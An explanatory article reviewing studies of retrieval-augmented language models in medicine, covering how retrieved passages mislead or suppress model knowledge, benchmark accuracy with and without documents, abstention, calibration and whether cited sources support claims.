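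Harder questions could explain part of this correlation. When a case is unusual, the search is more likely to fail and the model is more likely to be wrong anyway. The gap for GPT-4o may well be small because many of the "irrelevant" passages did support the statement that cited them. The label meant only that they supported nothing on the must-have list.

The researchers also examined individual responses that were less accurate with documents than without. One patient had asked, "What is the safest amount of Advil to take at one time?" With documents, GPT-4o answered that 400 mg was the safest dose. Several of the retrieved studies had given volunteers 400 mg of ibuprofen, the painkiller in Advil, as the standard single dose, for example to check whether two versions of the drug reach the blood in the same way. The passages were genuine medical research about the right drug, but a dose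 commonly used in trials is not necessarily the safest, and the model treated it as if it were.

Another patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people. The retriever returned passages about Poison Ivy, a character in DC comics, and a 1992 film of the same name. Llama described the fictional character and did not answer the question. The corpus included all of Wikipedia, and a corpus of only medical sources would probably have avoided this mix-up. Even so, Llama should have inferred from the word "contagious" that the patient meant the plant.

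Retrieved passages can also mislead a model about a number or the meaning of a question. Without a passage, GPT-4o correctly judged a blood level of 28 ng/mL of the hormone prolactin to be normal. Given a passage that set the upper limit at 25 ng/mL, it called the level abnormal, although that limit did not fit the case in the question. When a patient asked how long "this year's flu" usually lasts, both models explained from memory how long a person stays ill. Given documents about past epidemics, they described the length of the flu season instead.

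Closed-book models make dosing errors too, but in these cases the model had a usable answer and replaced it with something from the passages. A doctor who opened the ibuprofen references would find real studies that mention 400 mg, which makes the error harder to catch than an invented reference. Kim and colleagues inferred the cause by reading the passages alongside the answers. They chose the cases because the answers had got worse, so the cases illustrate how such errors happen but not how often.

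### Which passages distract

Outside medicine, researchers have measured this effect more directly. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave a model a question and one passage that did not contain the answer. They told the model to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not answer the question. The distracting effect of passage *p* on question *q* is the probability that the model fails to do so:

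$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

In the kidney question, to use invented numbers, a passage about hip replacement might lead the model to abstain with probability 0.98, for a distracting effect of 0.02. A passage giving the antibiotic's standard dose might lower the probability of abstaining to 0.3, for an effect of 0.7. The second passage names the right drug and gives a dose in the right units, but the dose is wrong for this patient.

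A model that ignored the instruction and answered correctly from memory would also get a high score, so the measure does not cleanly distinguish a misled model from a knowledgeable one. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use it only to compare passages for the same question. They also checked it against a more practical test, in which the model received a distracting passage together with one that contained the answer. Passages with a higher distracting effect lowered accuracy more.

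These tests used four sets of general-knowledge questions, with Wikipedia as the corpus and seven models of different sizes. The irrelevant passages that the retriever ranked highest were the most distracting, and adding a reranker made the irrelevant passages among the top five even more so. A passage that both a retriever and a reranker rank highly, even though it doesn't contain the answer, must closely resemble one that does, and such passages tend to mislead the model too. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that random passages did no harm, while related but unhelpful ones did.

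A stronger retriever finds more relevant passages, but the irrelevant ones it still returns are more misleading. This is not evidence against reranking, because the test measured only the effect of irrelevant passages and left out the gain from finding more relevant ones.

Amiraz and colleagues also used a language model to help write distracting passages. Some discuss a closely related topic, such as the birth of Abraham Lincoln's son when the question is about Lincoln's own birth. Others describe a hypothetical situation with a different answer, mention a wrong answer to deny it, or present a wrong answer as a possibility. Medical writing contains plenty of all four. Authors speculate in discussion sections, guidelines warn against outdated doses, and trials in children appear alongside trials in adults.

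Whether distracting text changes a model's answer also depends on what the model already knew. *EXCISE* (2026) tested this without retrieval, by adding misleading sentences to medical exam questions. The sentences most often changed the answer when the model was already undecided between the right option and the wrong one that the sentence favoured. Sentences aimed at a well-chosen wrong option reduced accuracy more than random ones, and careful wording reduced it further. Each of these two changes lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6.1 points.

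If retrieved passages work the same way, they distract the model most on the questions where retrieval is most useful. A doctor has little need to look up a dose that the model recalls reliably. She needs the search for an unusual dose that the model recalls only weakly, and a distracting passage changes that kind of answer most easily.

### Facts that disappear

An answer can also get worse because the model leaves out something it would have mentioned without documents, even if the answer contains nothing false. To study this, Kim and colleagues sorted the must-have statements by what had happened to the evidence for them. The table gives the percentage of each group that appeared in the models' answers.

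| Evidence for the statement | GPT-4o, no documents | GPT-4o, with RAG | Llama, no documents | Llama, with RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied and cited | 68.2 | 71.7 | 50.5 | 56.9 |
| Supplied but not cited | 65.3 | 60.6 | 57.2 | 56.0 |
| Not supplied | 64.2 | 62.1 | 51.3 | 44.8 |

The clearest evidence of loss is in the last row, which covers the must-have statements that the search found nothing to support. Llama mentioned fewer of these facts when given passages than when answering from memory alone, and its score dropped by 6.5 points. This was also the largest group, since the search supported only about two fifths of the must-have statements.

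The first two rows need more caution. The model's own answer determined whether a statement counted as "cited" or "not cited". A model that mentions a fact is more likely to cite the passage behind it, so the first group contains more successes by construction and the second contains more failures. This sorting probably explains part of the gain in one row and the loss in the other. The last row avoids this problem because only the search determined which statements went there. Each row compares the same facts with and without documents, so harder questions cannot explain the differences.

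In the kidney case, a closed-book model might warn the doctor to check whether the patient is on dialysis and to watch for toxicity. Given sixteen passages about dose tables, the same model might summarize the tables and leave out both warnings. Every sentence would be true and properly cited, and the doctor could notice the omission only if she already knew the facts or compared the response with one written without documents.

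Omission of this kind also appears outside medicine. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites tests on six models in which being given a passage, relevant or not, led them to disregard the answer learned in training in more than 60% of cases. For example, a model that can name the director of a film might fail to do so after reading an unrelated paragraph about medieval poetry.

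*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) arrived at a much lower figure, using science questions whose answers need several linked facts and a system that searches repeatedly. It defines a suppression rate as

$$\text{PSR} = \frac{\text{questions right without documents but wrong with them}}{\text{questions right without documents}}$$

On average, the models gave wrong answers after searching to 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory. This rate leaves out the questions that searching put right, so it doesn't measure the overall effect of searching. It would also include some answers that changed by chance between runs.

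The gap between 60% and 6.7% probably has more to do with the tests than with the models. The first kind of test puts a passage that may be irrelevant before the question and measures whether the model disregards its trained answer. In the second, the system keeps searching for useful evidence, and only a wrong final answer counts as a failure. A medical system that searches once falls between the two, because it looks for useful evidence but, as Kim and colleagues found, most of what it returns does not help.

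*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* offers two explanations. Developers train chat models to follow what the user supplies, so a model may rely on a supplied passage over its own knowledge even when the passage is irrelevant. Conflicting or noisy passages may also make the model less certain of an answer it would otherwise have given. The first explanation fits the ibuprofen case well. Neither fully accounts for the missing statements in the table, because a model can omit a statement even when no passage contradicts it. In those cases the model may have used the passages as an outline for its answer and written about what they covered.

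### Repairing the search and the reading

Kim and colleagues tried to prevent both kinds of loss with the query rewriting and the trained filter described earlier. Of the passages the filter accepted, 59% were relevant, and it accepted 66% of the relevant ones. GPT-4o, used as a filter without special training, was stricter. Of the passages it accepted, 70% were relevant, but it rejected two thirds of the relevant ones.

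To check the rewriting, the researchers retrieved 256 passages for each MedQA question. The filter accepted 13% of them when the search used the original question and 32% when it used the rewritten one. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, because no expert judged the passages.

The first version of the paper reports the effect of each repair as the percentage of multiple-choice questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly when given the top 32 passages. The researchers used the medical subjects from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which are general benchmarks. MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams.

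| Question set | No documents | Conventional RAG | Filter only | Rewriting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2 | 63.6 | 70.2 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| MMLU | 73.8 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 77.2 | 80.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0 | 64.2 | 60.2 | 61.8 | 63.1 |
| MedMCQA | 52.8 | 62.0 | 63.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 |

On MedQA, conventional RAG lowered the score, and the repairs turned that loss into a gain of nearly seven points. On MedMCQA, the documents alone raised the score by 9.2 points, and the repairs added only 2.8. On MMLU-Pro, conventional RAG beat every repaired version. Each set has at most 500 questions, so every score has a margin of error of about four points either way, and the small differences in the table could be noise. The pattern on MedQA is too large to dismiss, and it also appeared when the researchers replaced MedCPT with BM25.

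The questions in the fifth set, MedXpertQA, are so specialised that human experts answer only about 42% correctly. Llama scored 13.6% on it without documents and at most 21.8% with them. The 21.8% is the highest score from six different numbers of passages. It somewhat overstates the method's performance, because users would not know in advance which number works best.

GPT-4o gained less. Without documents, it already answered 92% of the MedQA questions and 93% of the MMLU questions correctly. Conventional RAG lowered its scores on those sets and on MMLU-Pro, however many passages it received, and the repairs did not raise them above its scores without documents. It gained only on the two sets where it scored lower without documents, by at most 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA.

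The repaired search beat conventional RAG for all nine models in the revision, but GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B did no better with it than with no documents. For these two models, the repairs only undid the harm the search had caused. This is an exam result, so it is weak evidence on the doctor's question, but it does suggest that a hospital should not assume that adding search to a strong model can only help. Kim and colleagues recommend trying a system on a small set of questions first. In the longer term, they favour systems that search only when the model's own knowledge seems insufficient.

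Training the answering model to resist distraction is another option. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions paired with passages chosen to be highly distracting, some of which they found by altering the search. They subtracted the vector of the known answer from the vector of the question:

$$E(q,a) = E_Q(q) - \lambda\, E_D(a)$$

Here *λ* sets how strongly the search avoids the answer. For the kidney question, the search would favour passages about the antibiotic that do not give the reduced dose. Models trained on such examples were up to 7.5% more accurate than those trained on ordinary retrieved passages. The tests did not include medical questions, and the method requires a model that the developer can retrain.

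Neither of Kim and colleagues' fixes can correct a search that starts from a wrong first answer, as happened with the child who had ehrlichiosis. The filter can only remove passages, not add the missing one. Searching with both the original and rewritten questions would reduce that risk, but the researchers avoided combining them in one query because the result was often too long for the retriever.

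None of these changes reduced the most serious errors. The models missed an urgent diagnosis in 6 of 40 cases under every approach Kim and colleagues compared. A better search can supply the missing dose table, but a model that does not recognise an emergency in the patient's history may never look for the passage that describes it.

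## The same model with and without documents

Giving a model documents corrects some of its answers and makes others wrong. Whether a search helps overall depends on how often each happens and on how many questions the model could already answer from memory.

Let *a* be the share of questions that a closed-book model answers correctly. If documents repair a share *h* of its wrong answers and spoil a share *d* of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

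$$\Delta=(1-a)\,h-a\,d$$

and the change is zero when

$$a=\frac{h}{h+d}$$

Suppose documents correct 30% of a model's wrong answers (*h* = 0.3) and spoil 10% of its right ones (*d* = 0.1). The break-even point is then a closed-book accuracy of 75%. A model that starts at 60% gains 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 percentage points and loses 0.6 × 0.1 = 6, for a net gain of 6. A model that starts at 95% gains 1.5 points and loses 9.5, for a net loss of 8. With *h* unchanged, the stronger model would break even if documents spoiled only about 1.6% of its right answers.

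Most matched comparisons give only accuracy with and without documents, so they don't show how many wrong answers the documents corrected or how many right answers they spoiled. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also counts both. The study tested Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 500 questions from each of three exam sets. The search returned five documents from a corpus of 10,000 taken from MedQA's training set.

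| Question set | Right without documents (%) | Repaired | Spoiled | *h* (%) | *d* (%) | Break-even (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 72.2 | 23 | 17 | 17 | 5 | 78 |
| MMLU-Pro (medical) | 80.8 | 11 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 78 |
| MedXpertQA | 14.8 | 66 | 13 | 15 | 18 | 47 |

The last three columns are approximate values calculated from the counts. The counts give changes of +1.2, −0.4 and +10.6 points, while She and colleagues report +2.4, −1.4 and +11.2. Either way, the model gained on the two sets where it started below the break-even point and lost on the set where it started above that point.

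On MedQA, 40 answers changed between right and wrong for a net gain of six, which chance could easily produce. On MedXpertQA, the 66 repairs against 13 losses are far too lopsided to be chance. The high *d* on MedXpertQA probably reflects lucky guesses, which almost any change to the prompt can undo. Its questions have ten options, and the model's 14.8% accuracy was barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

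### Exam questions

Much of the early optimism about medical RAG came from MIRAGE, a 2024 benchmark of five multiple-choice question sets by Xiong and colleagues. They tested 41 combinations of corpus, retriever and model, and reported gains of up to 18% over the same models without documents. The gains were uneven. For example, GPT-3.5 nearly doubled its score on PubMedQA but hardly improved on MedQA.

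In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on ten question sets, using four retrievers and four corpora. Two corpora were professional sources (PubMed abstracts and textbooks). The other two were Yahoo Answers (a public question-and-answer site) and HealthCareMagic (a collection of patients' questions with doctors' replies). The table gives average accuracy on the three exam sets: MedMCQA, MedQA and the medical part of MMLU.

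| Model | No documents | PubMed | Textbooks | Yahoo Answers | HealthCareMagic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 80.9 | 80.5 | 79.9 | 77.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.4 | 86.9 | 83.6 | 86.5 | 82.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.7 | 68.6 | 72.3 | 71.2 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 81.4 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 84.0 | 84.6 |

Documents lowered the average in 18 of the 20 combinations, and neither of the two gains exceeded half a point. Mistral-7B had the lowest average without documents and lost the most with them, so a weak model does not always gain from documents. A weak model has more errors for documents to correct, but it may also be easier to mislead, which would raise *d*.

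The scores without documents are surprisingly high. Llama-3.1-8B got 83.8% on MedQA, whereas Kim and colleagues measured 67.2% for the same model on a sample of the same exam. The studies used different prompts and samples. A higher baseline is also harder for documents to improve.

A cardiology test gave the opposite result. In *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 449 practice questions for the US cardiology board exam, with and without retrieval from 123 guidelines and textbooks. Every model scored higher with retrieval, nine of them by a statistically significant margin. DeepSeek R1, the best without documents, rose only from 86.9% to 88.1%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 76.6% to 86.0% and Llama-3.1-8B from 24.9% to 57.5%.

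Part of the Llama gain had little to do with cardiology, because without documents the model tended to answer "A" whatever the question. Much of the rest probably came from the corpus, which covered the same specialty as the questions. The questions are also behind a paywall, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training.

Pooled results hide these differences. *RAG-X* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which retrieval multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.35. That ratio would raise a model's accuracy from 60% to about 67%, or from 95% to about 96%. A single odds ratio above 1 implies a gain at every starting accuracy, so it cannot show the accuracy at which documents begin to do harm.

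### Patients' questions and overlapping words

Exam questions may be unusually well suited to answering from memory, but documents have not clearly helped with patients' questions either. *Does Domain-Specific Retrieval Augmented Generation Help LLMs Answer Consumer Health Questions?* (Fensore, Carrillo-Larco and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models on questions about diabetes, digestive and kidney diseases from a US government health institute. The models consistently did better without documents, although answers with documents remained competitive on scientific consensus and harm reduction. Precision@5 was 0.15, meaning that on average fewer than one of the top five passages retrieved for each question was relevant.

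Several of the scores in that test measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. One of the most common is ROUGE-L, which Nourbakhsh and colleagues used as their main measure for open-ended questions. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. If the sequence has *L* words, the answer *m* and the reference *n*, the balanced version of the score is

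$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

If the reference is "The dose should be reduced in patients on dialysis", the dangerous answer "The dose should not be reduced in patients on dialysis" contains all nine reference words in order and scores 18/19, or 0.95. The correct answer "Give dialysis patients less of the drug" matches only one word when order counts, and scores 2/16, or 0.13.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that documents raised the average ROUGE-L score by at most 1.18 points out of 100. Differences that small are almost no evidence of whether the answers became safer or more accurate. The largest gain on a single question set, from 21.93 to 28.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, came on BioASQ, whose reference answers draw on PubMed abstracts. A model that copies phrases from those abstracts would score higher even if the meaning of its answers did not improve. Fensore and colleagues provide somewhat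 stronger evidence, because their model-based grading and clinical review agreed in direction with the word scores.

### Where memory runs out

The case for giving a model documents is much stronger when it is unlikely to know the answer. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, built questions from the abstracts of 8,533 Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of many studies on one medical question. Each answer was "yes", "no" or "no evidence". Without documents, GPT-5 got 67.8% right overall, 79.1% on the most cited reviews and 59.1% on the least cited, as expected if the model recalls some reviews better than others.

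Wang and Chen then added different abstracts to the question.

| Text supplied | GPT-4o-mini (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| A random, unrelated abstract | 58.1 | 65.1 |
| Top three PubMed abstracts | 79.9 | 75.2 |
| The abstract of the source review | 91.6 | 93.2 |

The PubMed search left out the source review, so the gain in that row came from other papers on the same question. The GPT-5 figures with documents are less reliable than they look because Wang and Chen extrapolated them from 500 questions that the model had first got wrong. Retesting only those questions can show how many errors the documents corrected, but not how many right answers they would have made wrong. This method may also explain why GPT-5 appears to do worse than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini with the same kind of search.

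The questions themselves also flatter the models. GPT-4o wrote most of them, and on 75 questions written by people GPT-5 scored 48.7% without documents.

Documents also seem useful for questions about clinical guidelines, which change and differ between countries. Wang and Chen found that GPT-4o-mini correctly judged 94% of American Heart Association recommendations without documents. But almost every recommendation in that set was supported by evidence, so always answering "yes" would have scored even higher.

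Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, wrote 50 questions from the German guideline on oral cancer and asked five models each question with and without passages from the guideline. Three surgeons rated the answers, but they could tell which ones had used the guideline 98.5% of the time, even with the citations removed. The researchers therefore relied more on a judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, which received only the question, the reference answer and the response.

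On a five-point accuracy scale, the judge scored answers an average of 0.64 points higher when the models had the guideline. Mistral gained 0.94 points, while GPT-5's gain of 0.30 was not statistically significant. The share of answers with a false or fabricated claim fell from 42% to 4% across the five models, and from 28% to 4% for GPT-5. Documents can therefore make a strong model's answers safer even when its accuracy score changes little.

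Some of that improvement came from shorter answers, which averaged 264 words with the guideline and 484 without it, leaving less room for errors. A large reduction remained after Vollmer and colleagues adjusted for length. The absolute rates are less certain. In an earlier round, human reviewers had found false claims in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers without the guideline, compared with the judge's 36%. The reference answers also came from the guideline the models received, so a model that followed another country's guideline from memory could lose marks.

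This search was easy because it covered only one 156-page document, and the right passage was among the top five results for 92% of questions. Kim and colleagues searched tens of millions of passages on all kinds of topics and found that factual errors increased.

Some patients fall outside any guideline. *When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OGCareBench, a set of 639 questions based on published case reports, in which doctors describe an unusual patient and what they did. Each question presents a patient for whom the standard options have run out and asks for the next step. The researchers changed details such as age and other illnesses so that the questions would not match the reports word for word, and physicians checked every question.

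GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly from memory and about 82% with five reports retrieved from a corpus of 53,617. The documents must have corrected at least 59% of its wrong answers, and more if they also spoiled some right ones. That is a far higher rate than in the exam tests. The benchmark favours retrieval because the corpus always contains the report behind the question, whereas a doctor with a truly new case may find nothing comparable. It also treats what one team did for one patient as the correct answer, when another treatment might have been reasonable.

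Documents should help even more with questions about newly approved drugs. If a drug appeared after training ended, the model has almost no right answers that documents could turn wrong, so the gain is close to *h*. The *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025), on a medical model developed by a company, describes marked gains on rare entities and recently updated contraindications but gives no figures. In Wang and Chen's test, accuracy without documents was slightly lower for reviews published in 2025, which they attribute to the models' training cutoff.

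### Poor search or poor reading

Nourbakhsh and colleagues think the main obstacle is that models make poor use of the evidence they receive. To test this, they selected 100 PubMedQA questions for which a judge model found that every retriever had returned enough information. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose from 41% without documents to 66% with passages from BM25, so it still got about a third of the questions wrong when given the evidence. Qwen2.5-72B went from 38% to 35%, a difference too small to count as a change on 100 questions.

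Nourbakhsh and colleagues then mixed 20 unrelated documents into the passages, and Llama-3.1-70B's score fell to 26%. That is below the 33% expected from guessing, so the extra text did more than hide the evidence. The researchers acknowledge that none of these tests directly measures whether a model used the passages.

In Wang and Chen's study, GPT-4o-mini got 20.1% of the questions wrong with retrieved PubMed abstracts and 8.4% wrong with the source abstract, so a perfect search would have removed more than half of the errors it made with retrieval. Some of that 8.4% may come from faulty answer keys, since human reviewers agreed with the generated questions and answers only 85% of the time.

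OGCareBench supports both views. Most of the 15 retrievers that Lee and colleagues tested ranked the right report first for fewer than half of the questions, and most models answered best with the best retriever. But models still made many mistakes when they received the right report. For four leading models, including GPT-5.2, more than 40% of these mistakes came from doing a different task, for example adding treatments when the question asked for a single step. A strict grader would mark such an answer wrong even if the additions were sensible.

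Older and smaller models seem to lose more accuracy when reading the retrieved documents, while stronger ones would probably gain more from better search. Few evaluations can test this. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of health care RAG. Only 47 had evaluated the search separately, and only 41 had checked whether answers were faithful to the evidence.

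### When neither memory nor the passages hold the answer

A system should abstain when it can answer a question neither from its weights nor from the documents it found, but early work suggested that having documents makes it less likely to abstain. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a set of passages sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer. Applying this definition does not require knowing the correct answer, so a system can use it when answering new questions. Their automatic labeller agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

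On general-knowledge questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained 84.1% of the time without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of the drop is welcome, because the passages often contained the answer. But when they did not, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

Forcing a model to abstain whenever its passages were insufficient would also lose many correct answers. Leading models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, mostly by supplying the missing fact from memory and sometimes by guessing on a yes/no question. Joren and colleagues got better results by combining the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its own answer. At a given rate of answering, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10% for the models they tested.

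In at least one later medical benchmark, documents made models abstain more often. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) contains 1,500 questions about facts that a patient's record never states, so the only correct response is that the information is insufficient. Without the record, Claude Haiku never abstained and Claude Sonnet abstained 20.4% of the time. With the full record, Haiku abstained 90.7% of the time and Sonnet 74.7%. Much of the difference from the results of Joren and colleagues probably arises because a model can tell from a full record that a blood result is missing, but cannot tell from a few retrieved abstracts that no study exists.

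More text made the models worse at abstaining. Every model abstained 5 to 30 points more often when it received only the latest visit instead of the whole record, and Haiku reached 99.4%. With the full record, a little over half of the genuine errors were invented values. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) likewise reports that four models handled unanswerable questions correctly 14.8% of the time with the full record and 33.5% when a retriever selected parts of it by meaning. On answerable questions, however, the models scored 50.2% with that retriever and 63.1% with a hybrid method.

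Passages that almost answer the question seem to cause the most trouble. *CLADE* (2026) finds that passages pointing to the right general category without giving the specific answer are enough to make models guess. It also cites work in which an instruction to abstain worked when passages were missing but failed when they were misleading. In the kidney case, a passage saying that this class of antibiotics needs a lower dose in kidney failure would be true and relevant, but it might lead a model to give a specific dose that the passage doesn't contain.

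Closed-book models have the same weakness, though newer ones have improved. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports that several models abstained on 0% to 10% of medical questions even when the prompt offered that option. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), researchers removed key details from 100 MedQA questions. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly chose "not enough information" for about 80 of them and gave a definite clinical answer to the rest. Abstaining is easier when it is a listed option than in a conversation with a doctor, where it isn't listed.

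The system in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) splits a scientific claim into its conditions, compares each with the evidence, and answers only if the evidence covers them. Abstaining otherwise reduced errors on PubMedQA and a set of scientific claims, and often mattered more than the choice of language model.

### Whether documents make a model overconfident

A system could also abstain, or search, when the model's confidence is low. This requires calibration, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, measured how documents change the probability that a model gives to its chosen answer. They tested nine older models on medical multiple-choice questions, supplying a passage that supported the correct answer, three unrelated passages, or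 a mixture.

Supporting passages made many of the models more confident. Unrelated passages rarely did, but Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, was an exception. On MedMCQA questions that it got wrong, its average confidence was 0.51 without documents and 0.80 with three unrelated passages before the question. Llama-2-70B stayed at 0.38 in the same test. Whether retrieval makes a model overconfident depends heavily on the model, and these models are now old.

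Retrieved passages can also make models too cautious. In tests outside medicine, *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that models were very well calibrated when at least one passage supported the answer and less well calibrated when none did. When given only unhelpful passages, they declined to answer questions that they got right from memory.

Another common check is to ask the same question several times and trust the answer if the replies agree. Retrieval weakens this check, since every reply may rest on the same misleading passage. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) compared it with asking the model to rate its own answer. The paper used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On a clinical stress test, agreement scored 0.233,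 so wrong answers usually came with more agreement than right ones. Self-rating scored 0.89 on that test but only 0.65 on another set of medical questions, so it is not a dependable substitute.

She and her colleagues tested whether a system could use confidence to decide when to search. For Qwen2.5-32B, confidence had an AUROC of 0.781 on MedQA and 0.891 on MMLU-Pro, where documents made little difference. Its AUROC was 0.506 on the specialist questions of MedXpertQA, where documents added 11.2 points. Four other ways of measuring confidence did little better, and statistical corrections did not help. On 200 MedXpertQA questions, searching every time gave 27.0% correct answers, while searching only when confidence was low gave at most 19.0%.

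Five newer models showed a similar weakness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 96.0% on MedQA but 41.0% on MedXpertQA, where its AUROC of 0.408 meant it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Qwen3.7-Plus had the highest AUROC of the five, at 0.614.

She and her colleagues conclude that a medical system should search every time unless its developers have checked calibration on the kind of question it will face. That advice fits specialist questions, where the model gets few answers right without searching, so a poor search can spoil only a few. It fits less well where a model already scores above 90%, because a poor search could spoil more answers than it corrects. The scores of DeepSeek-V4-Pro show that a developer cannot use overall accuracy on a standard exam to tell which case applies.

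## Whether the citations support the answer

Suppose a system tells the doctor to halve the antibiotic dose and lists three references. She could ask four questions about each one:

- Does the reference exist?
- Is it on the topic, in this case the antibiotic's use in kidney failure?
- Does it support the sentence that cites it, by giving that dose for that level of kidney function?
- Did the model rely on it, or did the model recall the dose from training and add a suitable paper afterwards?

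A reader can check whether a cited paper exists with a quick search, and can usually tell from its title whether it is on topic. To find out whether it supports a claim, such as a drug dose, the reader has to read the paper, and even then cannot tell whether the model relied on it. Giving a model documents removes most of the faults that are easy to notice. The remaining faults are mainly citations to real papers that do not support the sentence that cites them.

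### References that do not exist

Closed-book models typically invent references, and Kim and colleagues' small Llama model still did so when given documents. Commercial chatbots do it too. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study of neurocritical care, 27% of the references from GPT and 50% of those from Grok did not exist. More than half of all references contained some error. Many of the invented references had plausible authors, familiar journal titles and consistent page numbers, and only a database search would have exposed them.

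Other studies found much lower rates for some products. *Trust, truth and transparency* asked nine chatbots for information about surgery. Five invented no references, including Grok 4 and two versions of Perplexity, which searches the web, while the older Grok 3 invented 34% of its references. But *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found that every chatbot, including Perplexity, returned invented references, except OpenEvidence, a search tool for doctors. The tasks may explain the conflict, since a model asked for a list of papers may invent some to fill it. The rate stayed about the same when the request was repeated.

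A system can block invented references by making the model cite documents by their identifiers in the corpus, which a program can look up. It is harder to check whether those documents support the sentence that cites them.

### Checking one sentence

Researchers usually check support by splitting the answer into claims, pairing each claim with the sources cited for it, and judging whether those sources entail it. A source entails a claim if anyone who accepts the source must also accept the claim.

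*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 advised a doctor about a pregnant patient at risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. The model recommended that the doctor tell her about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting at 12 weeks of pregnancy, and supported this advice with a short quote from a guideline.

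| Fact in the sentence | In the quoted words? |
|---|---|
| The patient should hear about low-dose aspirin | Yes |
| The dose is 81 mg a day | Yes |
| She should start at 12 weeks | No |
| Aspirin reduces the risk of preeclampsia | Yes |

The quote also starts partway through the guideline's sentence, so it doesn't show which patients the advice covers. Starting at 12 weeks is standard advice, and the answer may well be correct, but the doctor cannot confirm it from the quote. A judge that used its own medical knowledge would probably have accepted the 12-week start anyway, so judges have to ignore that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues gave their judge, a language model, only the question, the claim and the quotes.

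Two measures summarise the results for a whole answer:

$$\text{citation precision}=\frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

$$\text{citation recall}=\frac{\text{claims that their citations support}}{\text{all claims}}$$

If the four facts count as four claims, the aspirin quote has a precision of 1/1 and a recall of 3/4. If the system had also cited a guideline passage with the starting date and a trial of aspirin after heart attacks, recall would be 4/4 and precision 2/3.

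Citation scores depend on the size of a claim as much as on the quality of the citation. If the whole aspirin sentence counts as one claim, its recall is 0% when the judge requires full support and 100% when partial support is enough. The standard for partial support can also be low. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, two reviewers classed a source as partly supporting a claim if it supported only the broader topic. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

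Experts can judge whether citations support an answer, but this is slow, and most large evaluations use a language model instead. In *MedCite*, for example, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a system that cites PubMed articles and had a language model score its citation precision and recall.

### How often the sources support the claims

SourceCheckup, an early medical audit published by Wu and colleagues in 2025, uses a language model to check the web sources that chatbots cite in answers to medical questions. According to Zhang and colleagues, at least half of the responses contained something that the sources did not fully support. This standard is strict for long responses, since a response fails if it contains a single unsupported statement.

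In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) studied Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions, and those with citations listed 8.5 sources on average. A classifier trained to compare claims with documents then checked each statement against the pages it cited.

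After correcting for the classifier's errors, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that cited them. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave. The classifier could score only about half of the 24,060 statements, partly because some pages were unreadable, and the correction is based on 100 statements that people checked.

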